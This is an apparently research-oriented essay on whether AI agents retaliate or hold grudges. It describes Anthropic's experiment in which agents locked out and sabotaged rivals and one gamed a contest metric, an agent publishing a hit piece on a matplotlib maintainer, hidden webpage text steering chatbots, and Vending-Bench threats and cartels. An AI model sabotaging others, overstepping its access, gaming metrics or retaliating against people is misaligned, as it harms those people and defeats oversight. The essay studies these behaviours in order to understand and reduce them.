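This result counts against the idea that angry text makes models generally reckless. We can infer little from it about punishment because the task had no offender. Human anger is usually directed at someone, and a person furious with a colleague may still play cards sensibly. The models were also small (4 to 20 billion weights). An experiment on retaliation would induce anger at a particular player, then let the model give up some of its own payoff to harm either that player or an innocent one.

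### Where a grudge could be stored

A grudge has to last, but Anthropic found that the emotion vectors in Claude are primarily "local", meaning that they reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. In the blackmail test, activation of the "desperate" vector returned to its normal level when the model went back to ordinary emails. Anthropic did not find a persistent record of Claude's own emotional state in its activations.

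This doesn't rule out a grudge. Human anger is brief too, and Potegal argued that delayed revenge requires brooding. A model could similarly recreate an anger-like pattern each time it processed a record of the wrong. That record could be in the conversation, in a memory file or in the model's weights.

A model can use everything in the current conversation, including an insult from many pages earlier. The insult may have no visible effect until the offender asks for a favour and the model connects the two. In LudoBench, a short story about an earlier conflict changed some models' moves. A grudge of this kind disappears when the conversation ends or somebody deletes the passage that caused it.

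Memory files let a record pass from one conversation to the next. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes their use in the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents based on different models work together. Each agent starts a session with its memory file in its prompt. After 40 actions, it decides what to add to the file, and it summarises the file if it has grown too long. The summaries tend to keep conclusions and lose the doubts and reasoning behind them.

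In one episode, the agents played a game in which some were secret saboteurs. An agent called Claude Code had a technical failure, and the others voted it out. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure had been real, but the agents let their vote stand. One of them later wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

That sentence could sustain a grudge even after everyone who knew the truth had corrected it. If the agent read it in a later session, it would find a statement, apparently its own, that a colleague had lied. It could then reasonably distrust that colleague without being angry, even though the record was wrong. Kozobarich does not report that the agent treated Claude Code worse afterwards, so the episode shows how an accusation can persist, but it is not evidence that the agent held a grudge.

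Groups can also preserve a grievance. The Village agents spent a day searching for a document that did not exist, then interpreted a human's correction as gaslighting. One agent later wrote a history that presented the incident as a formative moment in which the agents had trusted their collective experience over the people in authority. An agent that joined afterward could read this history and inherit the grievance.

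The third place a grudge could be stored is the weights. A model trained further on transcripts or news reports about what a company did to an earlier model could learn both the facts and to respond to that company with hostility. Every copy of the model would then have this tendency in every conversation. Training on rewards would more easily produce a general habit, such as retaliating against anyone who breaks an agreement, unless the same offender appeared often enough for the model to learn to recognise it.

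Training can change a model's emotional tendencies. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 acquired its emotion vectors while learning to predict text, and that later training made emotions such as "broody" and "gloomy" more active and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. A grudge is directed at someone, so a general tendency to brood is not a grudge.

An experimenter could find where a suspected grudge is stored by removing one record at a time. If deleting the passage about the wrong stops the hostility, the conversation was sustaining it. If the hostility returns in a new conversation but emptying the memory file stops it, the grudge was stored in the file. Hostility that persists after both changes must come from the weights or from something in the new prompt. Comparing the model with a version from before the training suspected of causing the hostility would help to tell which.

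## Retaliation by AI agents with real tools

In a game, a language model can retaliate only by choosing a move or a price. Outside games, developers give models tools to run commands, change files and publish on the web, and an agent can do real harm with them. The evidence on whether such agents retaliate comes from one large controlled experiment and a few incidents. The best documented incident is an attack on a volunteer programmer in February 2026.

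### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic reported the experiment in August 2026, together with its pricing games. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model had access to the same server, which ran a Python program. Each copy had to move the program to a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go, and at first none of them knew about the others. The program could end up in only one language, so at most one copy could succeed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and observed each episode for four hours.

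The conflict could start without hostility, because an agent that installed its own version, as instructed, undid another agent's work. But all the models quickly treated the others' interference as deliberate. They began to guard their own work and sabotage their rivals', using increasingly aggressive methods. They locked each other out of the server, ran programs that kept shutting down a rival's software, and disguised their own software as a rival's.

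The assumption was wrong, because each agent was only following its instructions. A misperceived move can start the same kind of feud between two players who both use contrite tit-for-tat.

Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98 per cent) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes were settled by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

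The figure of 98 per cent overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of those episodes, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic found that its most capable models often did this, and concluded that models that are better at carrying out tasks can use force sooner without being better at cooperating. Still, an agent acting mainly to hurt its rivals would have had no reason to let them back in after winning.

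### Sabotage as retaliation or as clearing the way

The sabotage need not have been retaliation, because an agent might shut down a rival's software only to stop it from overwriting the agent's work in the next few minutes. An agent with that motive would treat a faulty script the same way. Perolat and colleagues' agents removed rivals from the orchard for a similar reason.

Some of the reasoning that Anthropic quotes fits this explanation. A copy of Mythos Preview considered revoking the other two agents' access, which it called "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against an endless conflict that would leave the server unusable. It reasoned about what would happen next and did not mention what the other agents deserved.

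The role of intent, however, makes the sabotage look more like retaliation. It began after the agents had decided that their rivals were hostile. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions, and then stopped escalating. People also punish less when they don't think that anyone meant to harm them. But learning about the conflicting instructions would change a calculating agent's behaviour too. Rivals with their own orders are unlikely to give up, so it makes sense to ask a human which order should stand.

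A control condition could help separate these explanations. Suppose an automatic backup program, with no agent behind it, kept restoring the old Python version. If the agents attacked the backup program as harshly as they attacked each other, they would be removing obstacles. If they were harsher towards each other, or kept attacking a rival that had already withdrawn, retaliation would be the better explanation. Anthropic doesn't report either comparison.

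The way the truces came about is evidence against grudges. Agents left written apologies for one another, and a copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly". Unlike Mistral Large 3, which apologized without acting on it, these agents also deleted their harmful code, explained how the conflict had arisen and asked for a human to step in.

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and handed over the program, although this meant abandoning their own users' instructions. They did not try to wreck the winning version, as a vengeful agent might have.

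However, the truce had at most the rest of the four hours in which to break down, and Anthropic doesn't report giving the agents another task together. To look for a grudge, researchers could assign a new task after the truce and let each agent choose whether to help a former saboteur or an equally skilled newcomer. They would also need to make clear that the former saboteur no longer had any reason to interfere, so that caution wouldn't explain a preference for the newcomer.

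### How far the experiment generalises

Anthropic deliberately gave the agents orders they could not all carry out. The percentages therefore show how models resolve such a conflict, but not how often one arises. Anthropic says behaviour it observed in real deployment inspired the experiment, so the situation is not purely artificial, but the company doesn't describe those cases or say how many there were.

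The three agents were also copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could talk to each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Three copies may escalate together for the same reason, but they may also agree on a truce more easily. A group of models from different companies could do better or worse.

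Anthropic blames the worst escalation on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points to overeagerness, meaning that an agent pursues its task too single-mindedly. Neither explanation involves a wish to punish. Anderson expects that as companies train agents harder to complete tasks, small mistakes in their instructions could cause conflict even between agents that are supposed to cooperate.

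Anderson also describes a case in which training seems to have produced threats. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market where agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Training an agent to resist exploitation may therefore also make it more likely to threaten retaliation.

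### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

matplotlib is a free software library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain it. In early 2026 he found a way to make a few lines of its code slightly faster, but instead of making the change himself, he wrote it up as an exercise for beginners. He spent longer on the write-up than the change would have taken, as Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains, because the point was to give new programmers a way into the project.

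An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted the change. Shambaugh closed the submission because the task was for human contributors. The project also required a human to be involved in any new code contribution.

On 11 February, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name, and linked to it from the closed submission. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a second post from the same day, describes how the agent searched Shambaugh's record and found that he had made similar changes himself. One of his changes made some code 25 per cent faster, while the agent measured its own improvement at 36 per cent. The agent accused him of hypocrisy and attributed his decision to ego and insecurity.

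The attack fits the definition of retaliation better than the sabotage on Anthropic's server does. It followed a particular act and was aimed at the person responsible, and publishing it did not remove any obstacle to the code. Rathbun's log has a section headed "Counterattack", and its list of lessons includes "Fight back".

But the log also contains practical aims. The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", to consider appealing to the other maintainers, and to document future incidents in support of "AI contributor rights". Shambaugh thinks the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code. If he is right, the post was instrumental punishment, or simply pressure.

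The wording of the log can't show which it was. People have written many angry posts about being shut out of software projects, and a language model continuing such a story is likely to use words such as "counterattack", whatever caused the attack. The agent also wrote the log after the attack, so the log is no more reliable as evidence of the cause than the models' explanations of their moves in games.

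### The apology

On 11 February, the agent published another post, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, and wrote there that it had "crossed a line". It left the attack online. It kept submitting code to other projects, but Shambaugh knows of no further attacks.

The agent gave up its campaign even though Shambaugh had not accepted the code, which counts against a lasting grudge. It also counts against a plan to keep up the pressure until he gave in, though a calculating agent might have stopped once it saw that the attack was bringing it mostly criticism.

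Other people may have prompted the apology. Shambaugh's reply on the submission was conciliatory. The agent's operator, who had set it up and was running it, later said that when the agent reported the negative reactions, they told it, "you should act more professional". The agent may therefore have apologized because of this instruction, so the apology is weak evidence of what it would have done on its own.

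### The operator and the personality file

The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and came forward anonymously in mid-February. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work continuously through its own online accounts. The operator told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about its work, and otherwise sent it short messages such as "respond how you want". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

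OpenClaw agents have a personality file called SOUL.md, which the model reads at the start of each session. MJ Rathbun's operator published that agent's file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. One heading was "Don't stand down". The instruction under "The Only Real Rule" was "Don't be an asshole", which ought to have counted against publishing the post.

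The file contains no mention of revenge and no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it is, because it usually takes elaborate tricks to get around a model's safeguards. A few sentences of plain English may have been enough here, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents needed an envy term.

It isn't clear who wrote all of those sentences. The standard OpenClaw file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added or changed. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like a language model's. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there. If it wrote the combative lines itself, its tendency to retaliate developed through its own editing, without any change to the model's weights.

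### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without being told to, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI.

Part of Shambaugh's evidence is the account's activity on GitHub, the website where the code is kept. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and he found that the attack appeared eight hours in. The posts were long, followed one another quickly and contained obvious factual errors. They also looked different from the operator's own writing, including in the shape of the apostrophes.

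This is good evidence that a machine wrote the text, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it. The operator could have sent an instruction at any point in the 59 hours without it appearing in the public record. Nearly everything known about the agent's instructions comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their own part. However, a person who wanted to cause trouble would have been less likely to let the agent apologise so soon and then stop.

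Outsiders also can't tell which model wrote the attack, because the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The incident therefore can't be used to compare one developer's models with another's.

Researchers could still learn a lot by recreating the situation in a simulated project. They could give the published personality file to agents based on different models, let them submit code, and vary the rejection. In some runs the maintainer would say that the task was for humans only, in others that the code had a fault, and in others an automatic filter would reject it. If the agents attacked only when told that the task was for humans, that would suggest they were responding to perceived unfairness. Removing "Don't stand down" from the file would show how much the attacks depended on that line.

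To test for revenge, the researchers could tell the agent that the project had closed for good and that the maintainer had left programming. An attack then couldn't get the code accepted or change how the maintainer treated other agents. The agent might still attack to influence other projects, so the researchers would also have to give it a way to harm the maintainer that nobody else would hear about.

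### Chatbots and Kevin Roose

The effects of the attack on Shambaugh outlasted the apology. About a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent, mostly where people had read its post but not his account. Shambaugh also wondered what other AI agents would conclude from the post when they searched for his name, and something similar had already happened to another person.

In February 2023, the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose published an unsettling conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which called itself Sydney. Within a few weeks, Microsoft changed Bing so that users could no longer bring out the Sydney persona. In 2024, Roose found that chatbots from other companies spoke badly of him. Bhargava's *How To Get Hated by AI* reports that Meta's Llama 3 answered a question about Roose with "I hate Kevin Roose".

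Roose theorised that the models had learned from reports of the episode to connect his name with the end of a well-known chatbot, according to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*. "In other words, they saw me as a threat," he wrote. This looks like a grudge held on behalf of another machine, since Roose had done nothing to Llama 3.

A simpler explanation comes from Bjarnason, a web developer, who argues that a model that says it hates Roose is only producing a common response to his name in its training text. Many people had written about Roose and Sydney, and some were hostile to him.

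The case of Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, supports this explanation. Microsoft's Copilot wrongly accused him of crimes he had covered for years. His name had appeared next to descriptions of crimes, and the model confused him with the people he reported on. It had no grievance against him, and a model can likewise describe another reporter as an enemy of AI without having one.

Roose also tried to change the chatbots' attitude by adding white text to his website, invisible to human visitors, that told AI models to describe him favourably. Within days, chatbots were praising him and mentioning the negative coverage only when asked. He could not rule out a coincidence, but the hidden text included a deliberately false claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated the claim and labelled it as a joke, so it had evidently read the text.

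Companies do not normally retrain a model within days of a change to one website, so the chatbots whose tone changed were probably reading web pages as they answered. At least part of their hostility, then, probably came from those pages rather than their weights. A hidden paragraph of praise would not have won over a person who resented Roose. The incident also fits the definition of a grudge poorly because the chatbots only described him unkindly. Nobody reported that they refused him help or gave him worse answers.

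The harm could be greater if an agent with tools relied on such descriptions, for example to decide whose job application to forward. It could then treat someone worse because that person once quarreled with a different AI system, even if the agent had no lasting hostility of its own.

*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes how the writings of the chatbot Sydney passed through social networks, blogs and newspapers into the training data of later models. The researchers could then ask newer models to write fables as Sydney. The original chatbot had talked of retaliation, and Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists one of its best-known lines, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". A later model can imitate that character, but writing a fable in Sydney's voice is not evidence that the model would act on the threat.

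### Other incidents and the question of frequency

The matplotlib attack is the only clear public case of retaliation among the incidents described here. Other recent incidents did more damage or involved more agents, but in most of them nobody had wronged the agents. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to do better on a test. In August, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, described an agent that used fake identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the agent was not responding to a rejection.

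Larger collections of incidents don't show whether AI agents retaliate either. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for public evidence of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users did not want, because behaviour in laboratory tests may not occur in ordinary use. They documented nearly 700 cases, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), including agents that ignored instructions, evaded safeguards or deleted emails and files without permission. An agent can do any of these things without responding to a wrong, so the total is not a count of retaliation.

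Published cases are also a poor guide to how common a behaviour is. An agent that publishes an attack on a named person is more likely to make the news than one that accepts a rejection and moves on. Quieter retaliation, such as doing careless work for a rude user, might go unnoticed. One striking event can also generate many reports. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is one of several reports filed under a single incident, and the word "allegedly" still qualifies the agent's publication of the post in that incident's title.

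If agents attacked a maintainer after one rejection in 10,000, then 50,000 rejections a year would lead to about five attacks, and perhaps one or two would become widely known. The same one or two well-known cases could result from a rate of one in 100 if there were only 500 rejections and most of the attacks went unnoticed. To tell the two rates apart, researchers would need to know how many agent submissions maintainers had rejected. GitHub keeps a public record of closed submissions, but agents often use accounts that look like anyone else's, so researchers would first have to identify the agents' submissions.

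## Whether learned punishment can become a preference for revenge

Attacks like the one on Shambaugh may be rare now, but training could make them more common. If developers train agents alongside other agents, an agent will sometimes benefit from punishing another that cheats. An agent trained this way might punish only when it expects a benefit, or it might develop a preference for the harm itself.

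Macé and colleagues argued in 2023 that learned punishment can become a preference for revenge. They work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. They worry about preferences more than habits because an agent that wants something will generally act to keep wanting it. A preference for revenge could therefore outlast the training that produced it.

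### Four routes to spite

Spite could benefit an agent by changing what others expect of it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver known to prefer a crash to swerving usually makes the other swerve. Training that rewards agents for getting their way could favour those that really have this preference, much as selection may have favoured anger in people. But Macé and colleagues cite a 2007 theoretical result by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya that selection doesn't favour caring about other players' payoffs when nobody can observe that an agent cares.

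Harming others can also raise an agent's score directly if the score depends on its rank. Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Suppose tournament players occasionally get a chance to remove 100 points from an opponent, who will never find out. A player that wants points has no reason to do this, but one that wants a high rank always does, and would even give up a few of its own points to do it. If it has 300 points and its rival has 305, giving up 1 point to remove 100 of the rival's puts it ahead, 299 to 205.

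Oesterheld guesses that this matters little in simple prisoner's dilemmas, which offer few ways to hurt another player at little loss to oneself. It also matters less as the number of players grows, because a random opponent is then unlikely to be a close rival. Ranking rewards harm to any close rival, even one that has done nothing wrong, so by itself it would produce general spite rather than revenge.

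The third route is imitation. If a company trains a negotiating agent on transcripts of people who turn down good deals after an insult, the agent may learn to do the same. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* reports that Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper exposed ChatGPT to verbal conflict and found that it returned the hostility and eventually escalated it. The university describes this as learning to "seek revenge". But the model gave up nothing by replying rudely, so the result is better evidence that it imitates human quarrels than that it wants to hurt anyone.

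*Workerville* (2026) tested whether language-model agents misbehave at work in the same circumstances as people. When supervision changed from supportive to adverse, three measures of misconduct rose by 46.8, 45.9 and 34.7 percentage points, and all six models showed increases. *Workerville* likens this to employees paying back an abusive boss. But every measure also rose when colleagues set a bad example or when the agent was given negative thoughts of its own. Hostile surroundings therefore seem to increase misconduct even when nobody has wronged the agent.

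An agent might extend a useful habit to cases where it no longer makes sense. For example, a purchasing agent might learn to penalise suppliers who cheat, because they usually behave better afterwards. If one supplier cheats and then closes for good, the agent might go on spending money to ruin the former owner, because it never learned to treat suppliers that have closed differently. Macé and colleagues think human vengefulness may have a similar history, since it probably arose as a deterrent but people sometimes take revenge out of all proportion. They add that some belief systems condemn sinners to eternal torment, which nobody would have predicted from the evolutionary pressures alone.

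### Agents that evolved a taste for punishing thieves

*Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014) comes closest to showing the first route. It simulated agents that could steal from each other and punish theft. Each agent used Q-learning to learn from an inner reward, which could differ from the payoffs that determined how many offspring it had. Natural selection acted on this inner reward.

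The agents typically evolved a bias to punish thieves that was too strong to unlearn. Their evolved bias against stealing was weak, so they soon learned to rob victims who didn't punish. A plausible explanation is that a victim who learns from payoffs stops punishing because punishment lowers the victim's own payoff, and theft then becomes profitable. If the victim can't learn to stop punishing, the thief has to stop stealing instead. People showed a similar pattern in an accompanying experiment.

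Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) analysed the trade-off further in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*. Flexible learning lets a player adapt to different opponents, but in a competitive game it can also lead the player to make consistently bad choices. How the thief and the victim learn from each other determines which effect matters more for each.

This is closer to revenge than the envy in Hughes and colleagues' agents, because the evolved motive responds to a theft and selection determined its strength. The agents punish at a loss because punishing is rewarding in itself. But the result depends on two layers: agents learn in one, and the other selects what they find rewarding. Companies ordinarily choose a language model's rewards themselves and train its weights on them directly. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) added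 the second layer to neural networks to encourage altruism. It selected the networks that produced each agent's inner reward according to the total payoff they led to. The same procedure could favour a taste for punishing if agents with that taste earned more.

### Threats that training never tests

Macé and colleagues also argue that training may fail to correct excessive harshness. In their toy example, training settles on cooperation backed by grim trigger. Since no agent defects, no agent carries out the threat, so training provides no pressure to reduce it.

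Suppose that defecting gains a player 2 points, and that each agent would respond with a fine, losing 1 point itself for every 10 it takes away. Any fine above 2 points is enough to deter defection. While everyone cooperates, no fines are imposed, so an agent that would fine a defector 3 points scores the same as one that would fine 3,000. If the fine drifts below 2, partners can discover that defecting is profitable, and training gets a chance to raise the fine again. Upward drift doesn't change anyone's score, so training puts a lower limit on harshness but no upper limit.

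Mistakes limit how large the fine can get. If a partner defects by accident in one round out of 100, the agent with the fine of 3,000 loses 300 points each time, or an average of 3 points per round, which is as much as it earns from mutual cooperation. The agent with the fine of 3 loses only 0.003 points per round, so training would favour it.

Mistakes are common because reinforcement learners explore by trying random moves and experimenters sometimes add errors. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds, and in some matches each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping. At that rate, two grim-trigger players have an 88 per cent chance of at least one flipped move in the first ten rounds. Weis and colleagues' agents also met many defections, because they played half their training games against partners that moved at random.

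But learners usually explore less over time, so the problem could return late in training. The trained pricing programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested had gaps that a rival could exploit, but their price wars were brief, so untested responses can be flawed without being extreme. A threat that training doesn't correct can become harsh, but nothing pushes it in that direction.

### Whether revenge is simpler than deterrence

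An agent whose threat to punish has never been tested could be following a rule without wanting to punish. But Macé and colleagues suggest that training may produce an intrinsic preference for punishing more easily than a strategy of working out each time whether punishment will benefit the agent. An agent with the preference only has to notice a defection, while one using the strategy also has to estimate whether it will meet the offender again, who will hear about the punishment and how they will react.

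How much an agent gains from the extra calculation depends on the cases in its training. Suppose punishing an offender loses the agent 1 point, then gains it 3 points from later cooperation if the offender returns and nothing otherwise. The table gives the average gain per defection.

| Share of offenders who return | Always punish | Punish only those who will return |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 1.85 | 1.90 |
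| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the first case the difference is only 0.05 points, so training could easily produce the simpler behaviour. In the second case, calculating doubles the gain. The argument is therefore most convincing when nearly all training is among partners who meet again.

The simplest thing for an agent to learn may be a fixed response such as "after a defection, defect". To have a preference for revenge, an agent must also represent what the offender wants and choose actions by how badly they frustrate it. A Q-learner's table contains nothing like that, so revenge would be more complicated for a Q-learner than a fixed rule. A language model already represents people's aims in order to predict what they will write, so it might acquire a preference about those aims more easily. Macé and colleagues accept that they would have less reason to worry if networks trained among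 other agents did not learn such motives.

An experimenter could distinguish a learned rule for punishing from a preference for revenge by making the usual punishment ineffective. Suppose an agent has learned to cut off payments to cheats, and it meets a cheat who doesn't need the money. An agent following the rule cuts off the payments anyway, while one that wants revenge looks for something else the cheat would hate to lose.

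Whether an early motive would survive the rest of training is also uncertain. In one scenario, an agent starts with crude motives that happen to earn reward, and these later develop into a coherent goal. Once the agent understands that it is in training, it behaves well to protect that goal, so an early preference for punishing could last. In the other scenario, the order of events hardly matters, and the result depends on what training rewards and what is easy for the network to learn. Ranking agents against each other could still produce spite, but removing an early habit would achieve little. Macé and colleagues do not know which scenario is right, and are not confident that developers could influence the outcome in either.

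### Reasons to doubt the argument

Reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, but that behaviour may remain a habit tied to one setting. Experiments on cheating have had mixed results on how far such habits spread. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports that models MacDiarmid and colleagues trained to exploit coding tests later misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, however, a model learned ways of cheating that suited particular contexts and sometimes found new ways to cheat in other contexts, but did not become malicious more broadly.

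An agent that can plan also has less need of a fixed motive for revenge. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) points out that people predict how cooperative a partner will be by inferring its intentions and motives, rather than relying on a separate strategy for each game. An agent with that ability could punish only the partners whose behavior punishment would change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls vengefulness "a crude instrument" for sustaining cooperation and predicts that carefully calibrated punishment would work better.

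This reply works well against the argument from simplicity but less well against the argument from commitment. A planner that punishes only when it benefits from doing so has the same problem as Jones with his briefcase. But it could commit itself to a policy of punishing theft without wanting anyone to suffer. Macé and colleagues consider training agents to have such policies, but warn that this may be difficult in practice.

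Companies also train current models to be considerate. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models prefer equal splits when they divide money, and estimated that they dislike inequality more than people in experiments typically do. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents that needed energy to survive could use 10 units of energy to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only one agent did so, four times. Agents couldn't aim the sabotage at a particular offender, so its rarity is stronger evidence against general spite than against revenge.

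Considerate behaviour may not be very stable either. Cook and colleagues could reliably shift the models' preferences by rewording the prompt or steering their activations. Similarly, strong steering towards anger changed what Claude did with the secret in Anthropic's blackmail test.

### Experiments on narrow training

Training a language model on one narrow task can make it behave harmfully in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, the models also gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved. The researchers wrote in *Nature* in January 2026 that many aspects of the mechanism remain unresolved. Training a model to punish might similarly make it hostile in other situations.

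The effect seems to have a partly shared mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models that had received different harmful training and ranked their attention heads, the components that move information between words. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model. But according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice make harmful recommendations. So a model trained to punish might become generally worse without becoming vengeful.

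In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a language model for its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. The model then behaved consistently more selfishly on unrelated tests, including dividing money with someone who had no say and answering a questionnaire about narcissism and rivalry. This shows that training on a simple game can change how a model treats others in different situations, but the model had no practice at retaliating because its opponent had done nothing wrong.

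To test for revenge, researchers would have to reward a model for punishing cheaters, then see whether it would give up some of its own reward to secretly harm a new cheater in a game that will never be repeated. None of the experiments described here did this. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes a related project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, in which Maxime Riché was training models to act spitefully in simple games and testing whether the spite carried over to other settings, but it gives no results. According to the center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), it has since decided to focus its experiments on malevolent personalities in language models.

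### Remedies and what they cost

Macé and colleagues recommend selecting agents by their own scores rather than by how they compare with others. Where organisers need a ranking, Oesterheld proposes dividing the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it gains nothing by harming an opponent. However, each entrant then faces fewer opponents (with 40 entrants, 20 instead of 39), which makes its score a less reliable measure of its ability. Outsiders could also restore the incentive to harm opponents by combining the two groups' scores into a single ranking.

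Nobody knows how much hostility would fall if agents were rewarded for absolute rather than relative performance. In 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* described it as largely unanswered whether relative rewards make agents more prone to conflict. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) offers a hint, though only from prompting, since language models competing in debates were less aggressive when a fair judge assessed them. Absolute scores would not always prevent a bias toward punishment. MacGlashan's agents reproduced in proportion to their own rewards and still evolved a fixed bias to punish thieves.

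Developers can also filter vengeful behaviour out of the examples that a model imitates, or tell the people who write those examples when not to retaliate. A strict filter might remove useful material too, since a model that has read little about revenge may be worse at predicting a feud or helping to settle one. Revenge is also hard to separate from justified punishment, because the two can look the same in a transcript. How much such material matters is an open question. *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025) reported that the Center on Long-Term Risk was investigating how descriptions of bad behaviour in training text affect models.

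Training with deliberate errors addresses the problem of untested threats, since agents have to carry them out and bear the losses. It also rewards forgiveness, as errors did in the evolutionary models. But too many errors would teach agents to excuse real cheating, and a cheat could learn to pass off its defections as accidents. Macé and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses. This requires the search to find the right situations and whoever imposes the penalty to recognise spite.

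If these measures fail, further training may repair some of the damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment a model had acquired from training on insecure code, even when the answers came from a different domain. The paper adds that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to remove, and a preference that an agent protects would presumably be among the hardest.

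### The risk of being exploited

The main objection to all these remedies is that an agent known never to retaliate is easy to exploit. A rival can cheat it, or demand most of the gains from a deal, without risking punishment. If developers make only the well-behaved systems less spiteful, ruthless systems could get better terms from them.

Macé and colleagues take seriously the risk that reducing spite makes an AI system easier to exploit, but they expect the effect to be small. Rivals often won't know what determines an agent's preferences, or will already have committed to a course of action, so reducing spite won't change their behaviour much. The remedies also matter most when other attempts to align the system have failed, and in that case the system that becomes easier to exploit is one whose goals people don't share. They conclude that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do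 good than harm.

The first reply also weakens part of their own case. If rivals can't tell how spiteful an agent is, spite doesn't deter them, so training wouldn't favour it as a commitment. If they can tell, training can produce spite by this first route, but removing it then leaves the agent less protected. At least for this route, the greater the danger of spite, the more protection the agent tends to lose when developers remove it. Spite that comes from imitation or from ranking gives no such protection when nobody can see it, so developers could remove it with little loss.

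An agent without spite can still punish. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour to deter it. Such an agent lacks the willingness to punish when it no longer benefits from doing so, but a published punishment policy that it can't easily abandon could partly make up for this.

The Vending-Bench case suggests that training an agent to stand up for itself may make it more punitive. Taylor proposed studying when this happens. Researchers could compare how often rivals cheated Claude with and without the training that Anthropic later dropped. This would show whether Claude's threats had been protecting it.
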